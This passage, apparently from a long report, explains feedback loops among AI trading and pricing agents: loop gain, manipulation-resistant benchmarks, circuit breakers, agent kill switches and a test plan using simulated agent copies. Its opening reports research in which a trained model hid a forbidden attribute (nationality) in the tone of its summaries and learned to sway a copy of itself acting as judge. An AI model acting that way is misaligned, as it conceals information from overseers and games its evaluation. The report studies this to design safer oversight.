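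In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training but not under MONA.

The problem returned when the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result in place of the overseer's judgement. The model being trained learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. This suggests that rewarding an agent's step for how other agents react to it can restore the incentive to steer them.

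MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. It may also keep an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. The language-model experiments had only two steps, and no other agents were learning at the same time. There seems to be no published test of these methods on a language model when other learning agents help produce its target.

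Ordinary evaluations have much the same gap. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that most of them use a fixed set of inputs, even though a model's answers influence what people ask it next. Some AI companies test a new model on recorded conversations from an older one. The questions are realistic, but the test cannot show how people or other agents would have reacted to the new model's answers.

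## Limiting and testing a target that must follow other agents

The forecasts of the ten services discussed earlier kept growing even though no oracle gained by moving the profit. If an agent must follow a live number, its owner therefore also needs to limit how strongly and how far the agent responds.

### Which limits lower the loop gain

In the earlier trading example, six agents each sell 20 percent of the previous minute's volume while other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute. The loop gain is 1.2. The table shows the effect of each limit if all six agents adopt it and none runs out of contracts to sell.

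| Limit | Growth factor per minute | Volume after 10 minutes | Volume in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 32,150 | No limit |
| Follow the average of the last five minutes | 1.06 | 7,120 | No limit |
| Move only halfway to the target each minute | 1.10 | 10,560 | No limit |
| Lower the rate to 15 percent | 0.90 | 6,860 | 10,000 |
| Lower the rate to 10 percent | 0.60 | 2,490 | 2,500 |
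| Sell at most 300 contracts a minute each | 0 at the cap | 2,800 | 2,800 |

Averaging and smaller steps slow this loop but do not make it settle. If volume stays 100 contracts higher, the average eventually rises by 100 too, and the agents still add 120. The delay may give a person time to step in, since a change takes about 4 minutes to double without a limit, 11 with a five-minute average and 39 with a twenty-minute average.

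For the loop to settle, the agents must respond less strongly, which here means a rate below 16.7 percent. An agent with a different kind of target can mix the live number with a fixed one. For example, a hotel could base half its room rate on the city average and half on its own costs, which would halve its contribution to the gain.

One owner cannot fix this loop alone. If one agent halves its rate, the gain is still 1.1, and if it stops selling, the gain from the other five is still exactly one. A cap at least limits how much a single agent can add.

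A price limit removes agents from the loop as the price falls. Each agent that stops lowers the gain by 0.2, so the loop settles once two of the six have stopped. The equivalent for an autobidder is a maximum bid. A halt stops all the agents at once but leaves the gain unchanged, so the growth can resume afterwards, as it could after the booksellers' prices were reset.

### When averaging and delay cause swings

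Averaging and smaller steps are more useful when the loop gain is negative. At a gain of −1.2, an error of 100 becomes −120, then 144, then −173. If the agents move only halfway to their new choice each round, the error becomes −10 and then 1. If they follow a two-round average, the error becomes −60, −24, 50, −16, then −21, and eventually shrinks toward zero.

This works when an agent chooses its output afresh each round. If the agent instead adjusts its last choice, averaging can do harm because it acts like the delay that made the navigation service's errors grow. Suppose an autobidder overspends by $100 an hour, and each update removes half of the excess it measures. With current figures, the excess shrinks steadily. With figures three updates old, the autobidder swings to underspending by $125, then to overspending by $150, and the swings keep growing. An average over 20 updates reflects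 spending from about ten updates ago, which helps explain why averaging made Snap's autobidders less steady.

Averaging can also make a loop easier to start. A stop-loss order sells automatically once the price falls a set percentage below a reference price. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models the reference as a moving average:

τ × dr/dt = p − r.

Here p is the logarithm of the price, r is the reference and τ is the length of the average's memory. If the price falls steadily by 1 percent a minute, a reference with a two-minute memory is never more than about 2 percent above it, so a stop-loss order set 5 percent below the reference does not sell. With a ten-minute memory, the same order sells after about seven minutes, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the next order.

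### Benchmarks that are harder to manipulate

An owner may be able to choose a live number that is harder to move. Many financial contracts refer to a benchmark, a published price or interest rate that summarises a market. Regulators found that banks had tried to manipulate LIBOR and EURIBOR, two interest-rate benchmarks based on banks' own reports. Between June 2012 and February 2013, US and UK regulators fined three banks more than $2.6 billion. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, then published its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013).

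The 19 principles are recommendations covering conflicts of interest, data quality and how openly an administrator explains its method. Principle 7 requires an active market with observable transactions between independent parties. Someone choosing a target for an agent can similarly ask how many of the trades behind the number would have happened at the same price if nobody had published it.

Traders can manipulate actual trades too. In the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak summarise their study of how much weight a benchmark should give each trade. In their model, the administrator sees the price and size of every trade but not who made it. Some traders hold contracts that pay more if the benchmark moves, so they may accept a loss on one trade to move it. The administrator chooses weights according to trade size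 to minimise the average squared error, knowing that traders will respond to those weights.

The best weights are almost zero for small trades, because distorting a small trade is cheap. They rise with trade size but level off for large trades, so that a trader with a lot to gain cannot dominate the result.

Suppose a benchmark uses four large trades and four small ones, and each price randomly misses the fair value by about $1. The trader who made one of the small trades gains $6,400 for every $1 the benchmark rises. Raising that trade's price by d dollars costs the trader 50 × d² dollars, so the trader profits most by raising it by $64 times the trade's weight in the benchmark.

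| Weight of each small trade | Distortion of the trader's price | Resulting rise in the benchmark | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (equal weights) | $8.00 | $1.00 | $1.06 |
| 4% | $2.56 | $0.10 | $0.44 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |

Ignoring the small trades stops the manipulation but also discards three honest prices. Giving them a small weight instead makes the benchmark more accurate, even though some manipulation remains. Duffie and Dworczak prove that, in their model, any benchmark that removes all incentive to manipulate is less accurate than the best one. Without a manipulator, equal weights would give an error of $0.35, so the defence adds about 9 cents to the error here.

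If weights level off as trades get larger, a trader could split one large trade into two and get almost twice the weight. Duffie and Dworczak show, in an earlier version of *Robust benchmark design* (2021), that if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which weights every trade in proportion to its size. In the 2021 version, they also identify the only linear benchmark that resists a certain form of collusion. In Jarrow and Li's model in *Index Design*, however, volume weighting encourages manipulation by a large trader, who moves prices more than others do.

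The median can be a better defence than the mean when changing each price has a fixed cost, as Hernando-Veciana (2025) shows in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*. Suppose a benchmark combines eleven prices of $100 and someone wants to raise it by $5. If changing any price costs $1,000, however large the change, raising the mean requires changing one price and costs $1,000, while raising the median requires changing six and costs $6,000. If the cost is instead $100 times the square of each change, raising the mean costs $27,500 and raising the median costs $15,000. When both kinds of cost matter, the best choice in his model is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices.

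The choice matters for automated lending, where software uses a published price to value collateral. Hernando-Veciana describes how a trader spent $10 million to inflate such a price on the Mango Markets platform, borrowed more than $116 million against collateral valued at that price, and defaulted.

A benchmark that resists manipulation can still be part of a growing feedback loop. Its weights add up to one, so if every producer matches the benchmark, the loop gain is one whatever the weights are. Reweighting lowers the gain only if it gives more influence to producers that do not follow the benchmark.

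### Trading pauses and the rush to sell first

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they stop trading for the rest of the day. A pause gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause in 2010 did, but traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it starts.

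Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain the rush with a model. Nobody can sell during a halt, so some investors want to hold fewer shares when one seems close. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes their test on trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose, and large falls became more likely. The pattern fits the model but could also have other causes, because a market close to a 7 percent fall is usually already in trouble.

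China's experience in January 2016 is stronger evidence. Its new trading halt at 5 percent was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) offers the explanation that some investors sell early in case others need to sell later. They lose money if that later selling never comes, but a tight threshold limits the loss and so makes selling early more attractive.

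The first US halt, in October 1997, may have had a similar problem. Trading stopped after a fall of 4.5 percent, resumed half an hour later, and stopped again 24 minutes after that for the rest of the day. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's 2021 report, the selling may have increased because the second threshold was close to the first.

The same report found no sign of a rush in March 2020, when the US market halted four times at 7 percent. Price quotes became steadier after each halt, and although the index fell further on all four days, its loss never reached 13 percent. This does not rule out a rush towards the 7 percent threshold, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, which left little earlier trading to study. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders held back from aggressive trading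 just before the halts. Both groups represent exchanges, which have an interest in defending their own rules.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied 10,000 halts on European trading venues in 2016. A summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling reports that volatility was significantly lower after the halts and prices still reflected new information, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Some of the fall in volatility would probably have happened anyway, because halts follow unusually large moves. The case for pauses is therefore reasonable when only price changes far outside the normal range trigger them, but weak when ordinary news can.

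### Halting the agent itself

An owner can also stop its own agent before an exchange stops the market. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, each language-model agent took four minutes to decide, so a halt that waited for the model would have come too late. A separate program froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. This was one of the halts that kept 400 agents from deepening the simulated crash described earlier.

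The program's main drawback was false alarms. In a calm hour, it froze trading an average of 0.6 times with agents based on DeepSeek's model and 2.4 times with agents based on Google's Gemini. Raising the threshold to five times the normal variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

A loss limit should stop the agent from trading instead of making it sell. Wang and Saxena compared both kinds of limit, set at a 3 percent loss. When the limit made agents sell, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each group's sales pushed the next group past its limit.

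They also simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks, which uses a band of 5 percent around the average price of the last five minutes. The pause never started in 300 runs where agents reacted to a false headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The owner of a slow agent should therefore compare the current price with a fixed starting price as well as a recent average.

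Conventional trading firms already face such requirements. US brokers with market access must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined seven published trading-agent programs and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the language model in any of them.

### A test plan

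The first test is to simulate the agent with more and more copies of itself. Wang and Saxena simulated 0 to 800 copies and ran each setting 50 times, using the same random events across settings. Without agents, a large sale lowered the price by 2.6 percent. The same sale led to a fall of at least 5 percent in 32 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94 percent with 300, so falls of this size became the usual result somewhere between those numbers.

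The owner can estimate the breaking point by running the simulation twice with the same random events and raising the number by 5 percent in only one run. If the number is still 1.5 percent higher one round later with 20 copies, and 3 percent higher with 40, the loop gains are 0.3 and 0.6. Extending that straight line puts the limit, where the gain reaches 1, at about 67 copies. Responses may not stay proportional, so the owner should next test 60, 70 and 80 copies, and should also try larger changes and lowering the number instead of raising it.

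Every input that many agents share needs its own test, because a test that changes only the target can miss a failure. In every run, 300 agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna crashed the simulated market after a false headline. These agents did not trade on price changes alone, so a test that only raised or lowered the price would have missed this failure.

The next step is to add different agents and vary how they act. The table shows Wang and Saxena's results for a crash that started outside the agents.

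| Agents in the simulation | Deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, deciding every four minutes | 17.3% |
| The same agents, deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| The same agents, each with its own cycle of one to ten minutes | 13.3% |
| The same agents, each splitting its sale into four orders | 11.2% |
| 400 agents divided among three models | 12.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with five investor personalities | 14.1% |

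Variety reduced the damage here but sometimes created a new problem. When the GPT-5.6 Luna agents received different personalities, the ones told to follow trends sold as prices fell. The large sale then caused a crash in every run, although it had never caused one with 400 identical Luna agents. Different models may also make correlated mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

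Because asking a language model for every decision in every run is expensive, Wang and Saxena recorded each model's answers in 36 situations and had the simulated agents act on the resulting probabilities. They checked this method by asking GPT-5.6 Luna for live decisions after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs with either method. But nine answers per situation were too few for agents that rarely sold on price alone. When they resampled the answers for 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs in which the market crashed after the large sale ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

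The breaking point should be stated relative to market size. In simulated markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion. The limit also includes copies run by other owners. If behaviour breaks down at 70 copies and an owner runs 10, the owner is relying on everyone else running fewer than 60.

### Steadying a loop with few deployments

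A simulation cannot show exactly how people and other agents will respond, so some of this has to be learned after release. Farina and Perdomo's 2026 method keeps the number of live versions small because each deployment rules out part of the range of possible settings, much like finding a number by repeated halving.

In the earlier cut-off example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.5 produces 0, so the next forecast should be lower. If that forecast is 0.25, the outcome is 1, so the one after it should be higher. After ten deployments, the search has two forecasts about 0.001 apart, one at one half and one just below it. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a nearly stable mixture.

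For a model with d adjustable settings and an allowed error of ε, the method needs about d × log(1/ε) deployments, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Reducing the error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent therefore takes about three times as many deployments. A method whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of deployments would need 10,000 times as many. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for small errors, no method can do much better in the worst case.

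The result holds even when feedback is strong, as in a loop with a gain of 1.2, but the owner may then have to keep choosing among several models at random. It assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a single organisation that deploys models, so it does not yet cover several owners who change their agents at the same time.

### Warning signs and who can see them

After release, the clearest warning is that the number rises while the outcome it is meant to measure does not, as happened with trading volume in the Flash Crash. For example, purchases credited to an advertiser's ads might rise while its total sales stay flat.

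A second sign is that agents produce a growing share of the number. A third is that separate agents' outputs increasingly move together. Shared news can cause this, so it is more worrying when it happens on days without news. If changes take longer and longer to fade, the loop gain is probably getting closer to one.

| Sign | Who can see it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The number rises but the outcome does not | The agent's owner | Whether other owners have the same problem |
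| Agents produce a growing share | The exchange or platform | Which accounts are automated |
| Separate agents move together | The exchange or platform, from their actions; the model provider, from their requests | The exchange may not know which model they use, and the provider may not see what they finally do |
| Changes take longer to fade | Anyone who can see the number | Whether agents or outside events are the cause |

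Published totals are not enough to identify the agents responsible. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) finds that in event-betting markets, market-wide data without identities cannot support findings about particular accounts. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects records of orders across markets. Regulators can use it to compare firms, which no single firm can do, but they cannot tell from matching orders whether two firms use the same language model.

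An owner can fill part of this gap by giving the same daily inputs to a few rival models and recording how often they would have taken the same action as its own agent. It can also ask its model provider how many customers use the model for the same task, and the platform what share of activity is automated.

These warnings help only if someone can stop the agent quickly. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for their AI models.
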